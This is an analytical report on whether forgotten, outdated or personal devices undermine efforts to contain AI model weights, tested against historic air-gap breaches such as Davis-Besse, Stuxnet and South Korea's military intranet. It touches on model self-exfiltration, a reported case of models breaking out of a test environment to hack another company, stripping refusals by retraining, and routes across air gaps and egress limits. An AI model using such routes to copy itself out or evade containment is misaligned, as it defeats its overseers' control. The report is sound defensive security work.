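# Forgotten and Outdated Devices as a Weak Point in Containing AI Model Weights

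## Model weights, isolation and the argument to be tested

A trained AI model is stored as a file of numbers, called weights. Anyone who has a copy can run the model, so the companies that build the most capable models keep most of these files secret, in data centres and on networks meant to keep outsiders out. Industrial plants and armed forces have for decades protected important machines in the same way, by isolating them from the outside world. This isolation has sometimes failed for ordinary reasons, such as a skipped update, a laptop brought from home or an unrecorded connection. Whether such failures also threaten AI model weights depends partly on technology and partly on how well organisations keep track of what they own.

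### What a thief gets

Model weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training. When a user types a question, the computer turns the text into numbers, combines them with the weights through a long series of multiplications and additions, and turns the result back into text. Most of what the model can do lies in those weights. A model with a trillion of them, at two bytes apiece, fills two terabytes, and RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, also put the largest models in the terabyte range. (RAND is an American research organisation, and its study gave the field much of its vocabulary, including a scale of Security Levels, SL1 to SL5, graded by the strength of attacker each level should stop.)

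A copy of such a file is identical to the original and runs just as well. Copying leaves the original in place, so its owner may not notice the theft. The thief avoids the cost of the data, research and training needed to make the model. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run the stolen model, the thief further needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the plan by which its parts fit together. RAND estimated in 2024 that the computing power would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief might be able to work out the architecture from the structure of the weights. However, a stolen copy doesn't include any improvements the developer makes later.

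Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and surround them with filters and monitoring. The filters and monitoring run on the developer's own machines, so a thief who takes only the weights leaves them behind. The trained refusals do travel with the file, since many safeguards "reside in the weights themselves", according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda. But the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how people with access to a model's weights can retrain it on harmful examples until the refusals disappear. Developers can partially defend against this by removing harmful material from the original training data, which gives the model less to relearn from. The report says this can work ten times better against such retraining than protections added later. It may also remove some of the model's useful abilities.

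Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall model weights once they are public, whereas a developer that runs a model on its own servers can correct a fault for every user at once. They knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND, however, counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing press accounts of a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Because there are so few known cases, evidence of how a theft from a guarded network might happen has to come largely from other industries.

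A developer can isolate its model weights by gathering them on a few secured servers, but it cannot do the same with what its engineers remember. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts weights with the research know-how behind a model, which sits in code, documents, conversations and people's heads.

### Two containment problems

Containment covers two jobs. The first is to stop people, whether network intruders or employees with access, from copying the weights. The second is to stop a running model from acting outside the environment its operators have assigned to it. The second job matters more as companies let models work as agents, writing and executing code for hours at a time, and it can fail. *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (O'Brien, 2026) reports OpenAI's account of models that broke out of a test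 environment and hacked another AI company.

The two problems overlap in self-exfiltration, where a model copies its own weights to a place its developer does not control. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to protect them from unauthorised access, release or theft, and the accompanying Code of Practice extends this protection to self-exfiltration. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for the highest of RAND's levels, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) classify models that might sabotage research or copy themselves out as "a distinct form of insider threat". They expect defences against hostile states to provide much of the protection against such models too, though their first draft contains no measures aimed specifically at them. In *Security*, a conference talk, Thiergart (2025)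 said that containing systems far more capable than people would gain time but should not be expected to work forever.

A neglected device could give an outside thief a way in and then a way out for a very large file. A model that its operators are running is already inside, so it would need only a way out.

### Networks, gaps and flaws

A network is a set of devices that can exchange data. An isolated network is one whose owners intend it to have no outside connections, or only a few strictly limited ones. An air gap is the strictest form of isolation, with no network connection to outside systems. People still have to move data across an air gap, which they do by hand, for example on a portable drive. In 2022, members of the CA/Browser Forum, which sets rules for the organisations that issue security certificates for websites, discussed whether a standard definition of an air gap that ruled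 out physical connections should also mention wireless ones. *Definition of "Air Gapped"* (Josefowitz, 2022) took the term to mean a separation that nobody can overcome without physical manipulation.

A sandbox works on a smaller scale than an air gap between machines. It separates a program from most of the machine it runs on. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a sandbox in its glossary as a restricted environment in which software can use only the resources it is authorised to use. An AI agent in a sandbox might be able to edit the files in one folder but not post anything to the internet. Such restrictions are impossible for some jobs, because they require the agent to act in the outside world.

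Egress is data leaving a network or a sandbox. Limiting its speed helps protect model weights because they are large. At one megabyte a second, a two-terabyte file would take about 23 days to get out. The draft SL5 standard would therefore put a physical limit on how fast data can leave the enclosures that hold weights, but the limit works only on exits where somebody has installed it.

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone make a device do what its owner did not intend. Once the maker learns of the flaw, it can issue a patch, a small update that removes it. NIST defines a *zero day attack* as an attack on a previously unknown flaw, and the flaw itself is called a zero-day. No patch exists for a zero-day yet, so even a well-kept device is exposed. Once the patch is out, only devices without it remain exposed to that flaw. At some point the maker stops issuing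 patches for the product, and flaws found after that are never fixed.

### Four properties of a device

People who talk about "old, forgotten equipment" tend to run together four properties that can occur separately.

The terms "legacy" and "unpatched" both describe the state of a device's software. A legacy device stays in use after its maker has stopped, or nearly stopped, supporting it. For devices at the edge of a network, *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners, defines the end of support as the point where the manufacturer no longer updates the product or monitors it for defects. An unpatched device, which may be of any age, lacks an available fix for a publicly known flaw.

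The other two concern the organisation's oversight of a device. A forgotten device is still connected, but nobody responsible for security is tracking it, perhaps because the security staff never knew about it. The term also covers forgotten services and user accounts. A personal device belongs to an employee or contractor, and the organisation does not manage it. The invented examples below show that a device can fit one of the four descriptions without fitting the others, or fit several at once.

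| Invented device | Legacy | Unpatched | Forgotten | Personal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cooling controller from 2008 whose maker has closed. It has every update the maker ever issued. The security team lists it, allows it one filtered connection and reads its logs weekly. | Yes | No | No | No |
| A server bought last year. A fix came out in March, but the team is putting off the restart until a long training run ends. | No | Yes | No | No |
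| A small test computer, new in January, on the office network. The engineer who plugged it in changed jobs in March and told nobody. It still updates itself every night. | No | No | Yes | No |
| A contractor's own new laptop, fully updated. The security team has registered it and lets it join a guest network only. | No | No | No | Yes |
| A wireless router that a technician brought from home for a weekend's testing and left behind a rack. Its maker stopped supporting it in 2019, and it lacks the final update. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

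Although the cooling controller is the oldest device in the table, it is probably not the most worrying. It may well contain flaws that nobody will ever fix, but people monitor it and have restricted access to it. The test computer is in better technical condition, but it is probably a greater concern because nobody will notice if its nightly updates fail.

The contractor's laptop differs from the router because an employer's policy on personal devices may cover it. *Shadow IT* (2023), a guide by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) to equipment and services missing from an organisation's records, discusses this distinction under its own heading. An employer with an effective policy for staff who use their own devices keeps some control over its data and can manage the risk. An unrecorded device may pose no risk or a critical one, and the employer cannot tell which.

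### The argument

Those who see neglected equipment as a danger to AI model weights rely on four premises.

1. Networks that their owners declare isolated often keep uncounted connections.
2. Organisations lose track of devices, and those devices go unpatched.
3. One such device can be enough to reach what the isolation protects.
4. AI developers are like other organisations in these respects.

In the first premise, an uncounted connection is a working path into or out of an isolated network that the people responsible for its security do not know about or have not taken into account. It need not be secret, and a maintenance technician may use it every month. *Data Security Standard 8* (NHS England, 2023), a guide for British health organisations, has a section on "the myth of a standalone PC or network" that describes how such connections usually arise. Staff connect the separate network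 for an afternoon to export data or install software, or they carry portable drives between it and the main one. The guide's advice is drawn from practice and does not count how often this happens, so the "often" in the premise still needs support from actual cases.

The second premise claims that organisations lose track of devices and that those devices then go unpatched. People who advise organisations largely agree on the first claim. The NCSC expects most organisations to have some unrecorded equipment or services, usually because employees were trying to get a job done and the approved tools did not let them. The second claim rests on the fact that the people who install patches work from a list. The NCSC's *Asset management* (2021) treats accurate records of hardware and software as the basis for getting updates installed. Automatic updates can keep an unrecorded device patched, as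 they do for the test computer in the table. But a device on an air-gapped network cannot fetch updates from its maker over the internet, so somebody has to bring them in by hand, and will do so for the devices they know about.

The third premise is that control of one device can be enough for an intruder to reach the machines that hold the valuable data. The intruder can use that device to try others that trust it or that it can reach, and so move step by step towards those machines. CISA and its partners warn that state-backed attackers use unsupported devices as entry points to "modern, supported environments". Their warning is about internet-facing equipment such as routers and firewalls, whereas the premise also covers devices deep inside a network. How often one device is enough will depend on what it connects to.

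The fourth premise extends the argument from power stations and military bases to AI companies. It requires only that AI developers lose track of things in similar ways and with similar results, not that they own ageing industrial machinery. There is some evidence for this. Thiergart said in her 2025 talk that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own workstations and laptops, although she expected developers to scale this back. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimates that the software of leading AI laboratories contains up to billions of lines of code, which makes it hard to secure. RAND noted that a company selling access to a model normally has to keep it online, which limits how far the company can isolate it.

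People draw two conclusions from these premises, one much stronger than the other. The modest one is that forgotten devices are a weak point in containing model weights, because a developer that ignores them leaves open a route that an attacker, or a model, could plausibly use. Someone who accepts this conclusion would want developers to search for such devices and keep good records, alongside their other precautions.

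The strong conclusion is that forgotten devices are the *main* weak point, so finding them should come before other security work. The four premises do not establish this ranking because they do not mention any other weak point. RAND's study distinguished 38 ways of attacking model weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-authored the study. The strong conclusion would require showing that forgotten devices matter more than dishonest employees, zero-days in well-kept equipment, tampered hardware and the rest of that list.

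## Isolated networks and the connections they keep

The argument about neglected devices starts from the claim that networks declared isolated often keep connections that nobody has counted. To test this claim against real incidents, we need to know how isolated each network was supposed to be, because owners use "isolated" to describe very different arrangements.

### Degrees of isolation

The loosest arrangement that people still call isolation is a network segment behind a firewall. A firewall is a device or program that checks traffic between two networks and blocks whatever its rules forbid. A factory might put its machines on their own segment and let only the maintenance office's computers reach it. Data can still flow in both directions, and the firewall doesn't affect traffic that takes another route.

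A one-way gateway is stricter, because its hardware can pass data in only one direction. A power station might use one to send readings to head office, so that an intruder there cannot send anything back. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires safety-related systems at nuclear plants to be either isolated or able only to send data, according to OODA Loop (2003). An outbound-only gateway suits a power station, where the main worry is commands coming in. An owner most worried about a secret getting out would install the gateway the other way round, so that data could enter but not leave.

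An air gap is stricter still, but people use even this term loosely. Contributors to Intellipedia, an internal encyclopedia of the US intelligence agencies, noted that some colleagues applied it to networks with no connections of any kind, and others to networks that only lacked an internet connection. They added that a network behind a series of filters is technically not air-gapped. So a manager who calls a system air-gapped may mean any of several things, and listeners may well assume the strictest.

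### What has to cross an air gap

Some files and devices have to cross even a true air gap. In *Air-gapped networks give a false sense of security*, Poggioli (2024) points out that the owners of an isolated network still install software updates, add new devices and remove old ones. SecurityWeek's *Air Gap or Not, Why ICS/SCADA Networks Are at Risk* also lists files that contractors and system builders supply. Employees make unofficial connections too when they plug in their phones to charge them, and those who need to work remotely but have no approved way to do so may set up their own remote access.

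Data gets into and out of an isolated network by two routes. The first is a *standing connection*, such as a cable, radio link or modem that joins the network to another one for as long as it stays in place. An intruder on another continent can use it at any hour to send a command and see the result at once. The second is *carried media*, meaning drives, discs and portable computers that people take from one network to the other. Nothing moves until somebody carries it across, so an intruder has to wait, perhaps for weeks, and may not know whether a program has arrived.

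A service engineer's laptop is a carried medium when it brings in a file. It may also be a standing connection for as long as it is plugged into the plant's network with its mobile modem on.

The incidents below are some of the best documented. The useful facts about each are what people believed was isolated, what connected it to the outside, who knew about the connection, how long it was open and what passed through it.

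### Standing connections

On 25 January 2003, a worm called Slammer got into the network of the Davis-Besse nuclear power plant in Ohio. (A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone's help.) *Potential Vulnerability of Plant Computer Network to Worm Infection* (NRC, 2003) is the regulator's account of the incident. The plant's network was linked to the corporate network of its operator, FirstEnergy, which had a firewall that blocked the kind of outside traffic Slammer used. But a consultant who supplied software to FirstEnergy had a leased data line that joined the corporate network behind the firewall. The worm infected the consultant's company and reached FirstEnergy's network through that line.

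The plant's staff believed that a firewall protected their network, according to SecurityFocus' *Slammer worm crashed Ohio nuke plant network* (2003). There was one, but the worm had not come through it. Others at the company had reason to look for such a line, because in February 2002 the NRC had issued a security order warning plant operators about outside connections that bypassed their protections. FirstEnergy's IT staff dealt with the order but did not tell the plant's computer engineers what they had done. Markey (2003), a member of Congress, wrote to the NRC that the line had reportedly stayed in place for this reason. If so, it remained open for about eleven months after the warning, though the NRC did not say when it was installed.

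Slammer flooded the network with traffic, and the operators lost a display of safety readings for 4 hours and 50 minutes and the plant's process computer for 6 hours and 9 minutes. The NRC did not consider the event significant because the plant's control and protection functions kept working, and it described no loss of data. CBS News reported that the plant had been shut since February 2002, when workers found a hole in the steel cap over the reactor vessel. Markey was still concerned, and wrote that future worms would also attack plants with fuel in their reactors.

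The NRC named two causes, the consultant's line and a missing patch. Microsoft had released the patch in July 2002, but the plant's computer engineers had not heard of it. The worm would probably have stayed out of the plant's machines if the line had been connected in front of the firewall or the server had been patched. Finding the consultant's line took no skill or intent, because Slammer spread at random rather than targeting Davis-Besse.

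The case also offers some evidence for isolation. The NRC's rules kept safety-related systems more separate from other networks than the display and the process computer were, and the plant's protection functions were unaffected, as one would expect if the stricter separation was working. FirstEnergy afterwards installed a firewall between the plant and the corporate network and required its network staff to document every external connection.

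**South Korea, 2016.** South Korea's armed forces ran an internal network, or intranet, that they meant to keep separate from the internet. In September 2016 they discovered that hackers had broken into their systems. According to Security Affairs' *South Korea's military cyber command was hacked last month*, a member of parliament's defence committee thought the hackers had taken nothing sensitive from the intranet, because the server they had attacked had no direct connection to it. In December the defence ministry confirmed that the hackers had got into the intranet, in the first breach of its kind, Stars and Stripes (2016) reported.

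The two networks met at the Defense Integrated Data Center, which brings together information from the army, navy and air force. Military prosecutors concluded, according to Choi's *Government Loses Lawsuit Against Domestic Companies*, that a group presumed to be North Korean had first broken into the company that supplied the military's antivirus software. The group had then entered the ministry's internet-facing antivirus server and reached the intranet through the point where the two networks joined. The intruders therefore exploited the supply of security software, which even a well-isolated network needs from outside.

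Accounts differ on how the two networks were joined. A New York Times article republished by Proto Thema (2017) describes a mistaken link during maintenance. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, Rhee Cheol-hee, another member of the defence committee, told the Wall Street Journal that workers had left a connector in place after maintenance at the new data centre, and that the intranet was open to the internet for more than a year. The ministry blamed the breach on "administrative carelessness" and a violation of its rules, according to Softpedia.

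The government later sued the network's contractor and the antivirus company for 5 billion won, claiming that they had failed to keep the networks apart and had not reported the hack after a police warning. A Seoul court rejected the claim. Whoever installed the connector must have known about it at the time, but nothing in these accounts suggests that the people defending the intranet knew.

Malware reached 3,200 computers, 700 of them linked to the intranet, according to the Arab Times. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of South Korean government computers (2016)* puts the leak at over 200 gigabytes of data, including joint war plans with the United States. Rhee told reporters that a year after the discovery, the military still could not catalogue nearly 80 percent of the leaked data (Choe, 2017, *North Korean Hackers Stole U.S.-South Korean War Plans, Lawmaker Says*).

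This incident is the most relevant to the theft of model weights. Two hundred gigabytes is about a tenth of a two-terabyte model, and the owners apparently did not notice the data leaving. The comparison is imperfect because officials referred to more than one ministry network, so some of the data may have come from machines that were connected to the internet anyway.

In *A Study on the hacking countermeasures in Military security*, Kim and Park (2017) urged the South Korean military to stop blindly trusting its internal network. They recommended tighter control over outside contractors and over the points where that network connects to the internet.

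On 29 December 2025, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a manufacturer, and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) from CERT Polska, one of Poland's national teams for responding to computer security incidents, compares the attacks to arson. That same morning, somebody also shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system at a smaller heat and power plant serving about 50,000 residents, and investigators needed more than three months to work out how.

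CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) traces the intrusion at a heating plant to a controller, a small industrial computer, with a built-in mobile modem. The controller communicated with the regional grid operator over a private mobile network, which is closed to the general public. The investigators ruled out their initial suspicion that someone had exposed the controller to the internet by mistake. A wind farm that the attackers had already broken into was on the same private network, and the network's settings allowed any device on it to contact any other. This left a working path between the wind farm and the heating plant, which had no apparent reason to exchange data.

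Each organisation had taken some care over its own part. The grid operator required wind farms to communicate with it through a narrow type of link that limits what an intruder can do. But nobody had set requirements for the administrative side of the wind farm's mobile router, and the attackers used it to get onto the private network. The heating plant had a firewall, and the attackers twice failed to log in to it, but they were already behind it. They had come in through the controller, which still had its factory-set password.

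The attackers had been exploring the plant's network since 18 December, eleven days before they acted. CERT Polska did not establish how long the path had existed. It described commands sent into the network and did not report any data theft. Staff restored the equipment quickly and no customer lost heat. Maintenance was under way on the day of the attack, so the plant at first blamed the contractor's engineers and reported the stoppage only for information.

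CERT Polska also asked other organisations how they had set up their private mobile networks. It found that the same permissive configuration was common in Poland and believes it is widespread abroad, but gave no figures. This is still the only evidence from these incidents about how often supposedly separate networks are connected, since the other incidents are single events. The team advises organisations that cannot check such a network's security to trust it no more than the internet.

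Netresec's *OT Networks Still Need Monitoring*, a commentary on the Polish plant case from a company that teaches network forensics, acknowledges that owners cannot always easily identify every boundary around an industrial network. It therefore recommends monitoring the traffic inside the network as well. At the plant, this would have given defenders more than ten days to notice something.

### Carried media

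A single lapse with removable media can expose data from an isolated network. In late November 2009 a South Korean officer switched a military computer from the restricted intranet to the internet and forgot to remove a USB device. The device held an 11-page summary of plans for a war on the Korean peninsula, and hackers apparently stole the summary, according to the Associated Press (2009). The networks may have been properly separated, but the computer and the USB device had been used on both.

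People also plug in drives of unknown origin. SecurityWeek cites a 2011 study in which US Department of Homeland Security staff left discs and USB drives in the car parks of federal agencies and contractors. Finders put 60 percent of them into work computers.

**The US military, 2008.** In the best-known military case, a program called agent.btz infected American classified networks. William Lynn, then deputy secretary of defence, made it public two years later. Lynn (2010) wrote in *Defending a New Domain* that the infection began when someone inserted an infected flash drive into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. The program spread undetected through unclassified and classified systems. In a talk that the Council on Foreign Relations published as *The Pentagon's New Cyberstrategy*, Lynn said the program reached the classified networks when someone used a thumb drive to transfer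 data from the unclassified ones. Until then, he said, "we did not think our classified networks could be penetrated".

So the route was an ordinary working practice, known to anyone who moved files this way, but the department's leaders had evidently not considered it as a way in. They banned thumb drives afterwards, and later relaxed the ban when other protections were in place.

Defenders discovered the infection in October 2008, but it is less clear when it began. *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response* (Nakashima, 2011) describes the first warning as a signal from deep inside the classified network, where the program was trying to contact its maker. A Brookings article put the clean-up at nearly 14 months. The article was about insiders who doubted that a foreign spy agency was responsible. Lynn had no such doubts, and *Many Hands in the Cookie Jar* (Hodgson, Shokh and Balk,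 2022) classes the incident as Russian espionage.

Lynn wrote that data "could be transferred" to servers under foreign control, but did not claim that any had been. A drive had carried the program onto the classified network, but the program still needed a way to get data out. Lynn was also presenting the Pentagon's new cyber strategy at the time, which gave him a reason to stress the danger.

The new defences did not prevent a later transfer of masses of documents from a classified network to WikiLeaks, according to a Washington Post passage quoted by emptywheel (2011). The government charged an army intelligence analyst with that leak. Someone with authorised access could copy documents without an infected drive or an unknown cable.

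*GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024), from the security company ESET, describes the clearest recent example of a round trip across an air gap. GoldenJackal is an espionage group that ESET could not tie to any particular state. ESET found the group's tools at a South Asian embassy in Belarus in 2019 and again in 2021. Between May 2022 and March 2024, the group repeatedly attacked a government organisation in an EU country with a second, newer set of tools.

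At the embassy, staff used USB drives on both air-gapped computers and computers with internet access. The attackers used the drives to move programs onto the air-gapped computers and information off them. ESET did not say whether the embassy's rules allowed staff to use the same drives on both.

ESET could not find out how the group first got in, and the evidence that secrets crossed the air gap is strong but indirect. ESET saw a tool on an internet-connected machine that collected files from USB drives and sent them away. It concluded that a matching component must have copied files onto the drives from the air-gapped machines, but it never saw that component.

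### Stuxnet and the limits of patching

Stuxnet is the strongest case against relying on good maintenance to protect isolated networks. Security researchers identified the malware in 2010, after it had been circulating for at least a year. Its makers, widely believed to be the United States and Israel, designed it to damage centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where the control systems had no internet connection. Stuxnet most likely reached those systems on removable drives, perhaps carried by contractors' staff who did not know the drives were infected, and it could sabotage the centrifuges without sending anything back out.

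The main purpose of the attack on Natanz was sabotage, although ESET says attacks on air-gapped systems are always for espionage, "perhaps with a side of sabotage".

Stuxnet exploited four zero-days in Windows, whereas a patch against Slammer had been available for six months. At least one of the zero-days helped Stuxnet get from a drive onto a computer, so prompt patching would not have kept it out. A complete list of the plant's machines would not have helped much either, because the weakness was in ordinary, known computers.

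In his talk, given while Stuxnet was in the news, Lynn estimated that up-to-date software, firewalls and monitoring at the edge of a network would probably deal with about 80 percent of attacks. The most sophisticated attacks would get past what he called "a patch-and-pray approach". The figure is an old guess, but the division it describes fits these incidents, since patching would have stopped the worm at Davis-Besse but not Stuxnet.

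Although the flaws Stuxnet exploited were rare, it still needed a route in, which was probably a drive that someone carried, much as in the agent.btz case. An organisation can restrict that route without knowing which flaw an attacker will use. For example, it can block the USB ports on most machines and bring files in only through one station where staff inspect them. An inspection that looks for known malware may still miss a new kind, but the attacker would have fewer chances, each with a greater risk of discovery.

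### Whether air gaps are a myth

Some people in the security industry conclude from such cases that air gaps are worthless. Poggioli writes that "the only thing an air gap accomplishes is a false sense of security". He works for Claroty, which sells security products for industrial systems, so he has an interest in persuading plant owners that separation isn't enough. SecurityWeek's article calls the belief that disconnection makes industrial systems immune to attack "no longer true or feasible".

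He argues that owners who trust an air gap tend to see no need for monitoring, and this part of his argument is well supported. In South Korea, a lawmaker who believed the networks were separate concluded from this that nothing had leaked. Investigators in Poland had so few logs that they had to proceed by testing hypotheses. The Pentagon had not expected any intrusion into its classified networks. In each case, people assumed the network was isolated when someone needed to check.

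The claim that air gaps accomplish nothing is much weaker. Poggioli cites GoldenJackal as an example of how cybercriminals can "easily" breach air-gapped systems. But ESET, which did the research, says that breaking into an air-gapped network takes far more resources than breaking into one on the internet, and that only advanced espionage groups have so far developed toolsets to do this. It was surprised that one group had built two such toolsets in five years. Slammer, by contrast, got into the Davis-Besse plant without anyone targeting it.

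Three of the incidents are also weak evidence about true air gaps. The network at Davis-Besse was behind a firewall, the Polish plant had a mobile link to its grid operator, and the South Korean intranet, if Rhee was right, had a physical connection to the internet for more than a year. All three show that a network can be less isolated than people think. The agent.btz, GoldenJackal and Stuxnet cases are better evidence about networks that people can reach only by hand, and most investigators believe that all three involved attackers with considerable resources.

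An air gap also slows the removal of large files such as model weights. Suppose that a spy's program can hide one gigabyte on a drive, and that staff carry a drive across the gap every working day. A two-terabyte model would then take 2,000 trips, or about eight years. A standing connection is usually much faster, although a large file can still take a long time to send over a slow one. The consultant's line at Davis-Besse was a T1, which carries about 1.5 megabits a second. Sending the same model over it would have taken four months, while a modern line could send it in hours.

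This advantage largely disappears if the person carrying the drive is the thief. Portable drives that hold two terabytes are cheap and fit in a pocket. An air gap is then only as effective as the rules about who may copy what and the searches at the door.

Another reason not to draw strong conclusions from these cases about how well isolation works is that incidents become public only when something goes wrong and someone notices. The cases therefore cannot show what share of isolated networks have been breached, and they may leave out the most successful thefts. They do show that such failures have occurred over more than twenty years, in organisations with strong reasons to prevent them.

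### A definition that fits the cases

A network can be called isolated when the people responsible for its security know every path into and out of it and control what moves along each one. This definition is more useful than requiring no outside paths at all, which hardly any working network could meet, because nearly all of them need updates, spare parts and some way to deliver results. The incidents show how either the knowledge or the control can fail.

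| Case | Did the network's defenders know the path? | Did they control it? |
|---|---|---|
| Davis-Besse | The plant's engineers did not. | No. The line bypassed the firewall. |
| South Korea | Apparently not. | No. |
| Poland | Probably only as a link to the grid operator. | Poorly. The controller could reach the plant's main control systems. |
| agent.btz | Yes, as a way of moving files. | Not well enough. A ban on drives came afterwards. |
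| GoldenJackal (embassy) | Probably, since staff used drives on both sides. | Not well enough. |
| Stuxnet | Probably, if it came in on drives. | Not against flaws that had no patch. |

Knowledge of a connection has to reach the people who run the systems it affects. At Davis-Besse, the company's IT staff had dealt with a warning about lines like the consultant's, but the engineers who ran the plant's computers had not heard about it. Defenders also need to know everywhere a connection leads. A record that listed the Polish controller as a link to the grid operator would have been accurate but would have left out the wind farm. This knowledge can also go out of date. If the South Korean networks were properly separate before the maintenance work, a single connector was enough to invalidate every earlier inspection.

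In practice, nobody can prove that they have found every connection to an isolated network. An owner can search for connections, monitor traffic and repeat the search after each change, but this only provides evidence, strong or weak, that the network is isolated. Whether developers can build air-gapped systems for model weights therefore depends partly on how completely organisations can inventory the devices on their networks.

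The cases therefore support a modest form of the argument's first premise. Networks that people believe to be isolated do sometimes have working paths to the outside that their defenders have overlooked, and at least one such setting was common in Poland. The cases give less support to the idea that old or abandoned equipment is usually to blame. A consultant was using the line at Davis-Besse, and the Polish controller and the drives were also in use. Only the South Korean connector, which workers reportedly left behind after maintenance, looks much like something people had forgotten.

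## Old and unpatched devices

Worms and intruders seldom got into those networks through old equipment. Old equipment matters more once they are inside, because they spread most easily to machines with known flaws.

### Why a device stays unpatched

A device may lack a patch because no patch exists, because installing it would stop the equipment or void its approval, or because no one is responsible for installing it. A network scan may not show which reason applies, but each calls for a different response.

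Devices that cannot be patched are common in industry. Companies typically replace office computers every three to seven years, but they buy industrial equipment to last for decades. Carhart and Hoff respond to security incidents for Dragos, a company that protects operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that run physical equipment. Their paper, *Practical Considerations for Legacy Commodity Malware Cleanup in OT* (2026), gives the example of a refinery control system from 2003 that may still run on Windows XP. Replacing such a system can cost millions, and its manufacturer may have gone out of business.

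Microsoft ended support for Windows XP in April 2014, so most flaws found since then will stay unpatched. Tenable's *Is Malware Hiding in Your Industrial Security Network?* describes how a cryptocurrency-mining program infected one XP machine, an operator's terminal at a European water utility. The program probably came from a malicious advertising website, so the terminal's web access contributed to the infection at least as much as its age did. Such programs mainly slow machines down.

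In other cases a patch exists but the owner cannot easily install it. Installation often requires downtime, and Carhart and Hoff write that a plant may be able to stop only once or twice a year, if at all. The manufacturer may also have to approve the change first, which can take weeks or months, and an unapproved change can void a support contract or a safety certificate. Switching off the vulnerable feature instead is also risky. Conficker and WannaCry, two worms that still circulate in industrial networks, both spread through Windows file sharing, which operators may need to see what their plant is doing.

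The remaining devices are those that nobody is responsible for patching. Carhart and Hoff describe how protection decays in plants where it is unclear who is in charge of security. An antivirus subscription lapses, or the program crashes on an ageing computer and nobody restarts it, and this goes unnoticed because production continues. The missing patch at Davis-Besse was a similar oversight.

An owner can replace a device that has no patch, or restrict what it can connect to. A patch that requires a shutdown has to be scheduled with other maintenance. If nobody is responsible for the device, the remedy may be as simple as giving someone the job. But a device can move from one of these situations to another. An engineer might have a good reason to put off a patch until the next shutdown, then leave the company before it comes. The engineer's successor then inherits a device that nobody touches,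 with no record of why it was left alone.

### How isolation becomes an excuse

Isolating a network gives owners another reason to put off patching, because they believe malware cannot reach the machines on it. After some years without patches, the machines are so vulnerable that isolation is their only protection.

The mistake can be hard to see because a shutdown for patching has a definite cost and an infection may never come. But small risks add up over the life of industrial equipment. Suppose a contractor plugs a laptop or a drive into a plant's network once a week, and one in a thousand of these devices carries a worm. Over ten years, the chance that at least one infected device gets in is about 40 percent. The worm may get no further than the first machine if the machines inside have the relevant patches, but if none of them do, it can spread to every machine it can reach.

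Isolation can even prolong an infection. The WannaCry worm, which spread around the world in 2017, has a kill switch that stops it if it can reach a particular internet address. A researcher registered the address, which slowed the worm on networks with internet access. Carhart and Hoff point out that the worm cannot reach the address from an isolated network, so it keeps spreading there.

Staff who clean such a network one machine at a time may have to start again. Conficker also spreads by guessing weak passwords, and it can return almost at once to a patched machine if an unpatched one nearby is still infected. Another old program, Sality, hides in files on shared drives and infects computers that open them. Carhart and Hoff therefore advise plants to restrict the connections between machines before cleaning any. They have seen many clean-ups fail because staff started cleaning first.

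### The cost of two outbreaks

The most expensive of these cases began on 3 August 2018, when staff at TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, connected a new manufacturing tool to the company's private network. Chen reported in the Taipei Times that they had not first scanned the tool on an isolated system and that it carried a variant of the WannaCry worm, which spread over the network to tools at other plants. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said the incident was "caused entirely by a failure to follow protocol" and ruled out a targeted attack.

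Microsoft's *MS17-010* (2017) patched the flaw that WannaCry exploits on 14 March 2017, almost 17 months before the infection at TSMC. Wei explained that TSMC could not easily keep all its Windows 7 machines fully patched. Patching required equipment suppliers' cooperation, and TSMC could do it only while the machines were out of use.

The outbreak halted production for two days, according to SecurityWeek. On 5 August, TSMC (2018) said it expected the outbreak to reduce the quarter's revenue by about 3 percent, but it soon lowered the estimate to 2 percent, or roughly $170 million. TSMC (2018) reported in October that it had made up about 75 percent of the affected shipments before the quarter ended, so much of the revenue was delayed rather than lost. In its annual report, TSMC put the loss at NT$2,596 million ($85 million).

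TSMC said the worm had not compromised any confidential information, and its accounts mention no injuries. Its firewalls failed to stop the worm from spreading, and the company has since installed an automated system to keep unprotected tools off the network.

A search of TSMC's plants for obsolete equipment would have missed the tool that brought in the worm, because that tool was new. The search might have found the unpatched machines that let the worm spread, but Wei's explanation suggests the company already knew it had some. TSMC's trouble came more from failing to check a new tool and from the difficulty of patching its other machines than from losing track of old devices.

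Old malware found at the Gundremmingen nuclear plant in Bavaria did no reported harm. In 2016 the plant's operator, RWE, disclosed that it had found several viruses, including Conficker and a data-stealing program called Ramnit, on a computer system in the plant's Block B. Reuters reported that the system had received new software in 2008 to display data connected with the equipment that moves nuclear fuel rods. RWE also found malware on 18 removable drives, mostly USB sticks, among office computers separate from the plant's operating systems.

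In 2008, Microsoft patched the flaw that Conficker exploits, so the patch was more than seven years old. Installing it might not have kept the worm out, because Conficker also spreads on removable drives.

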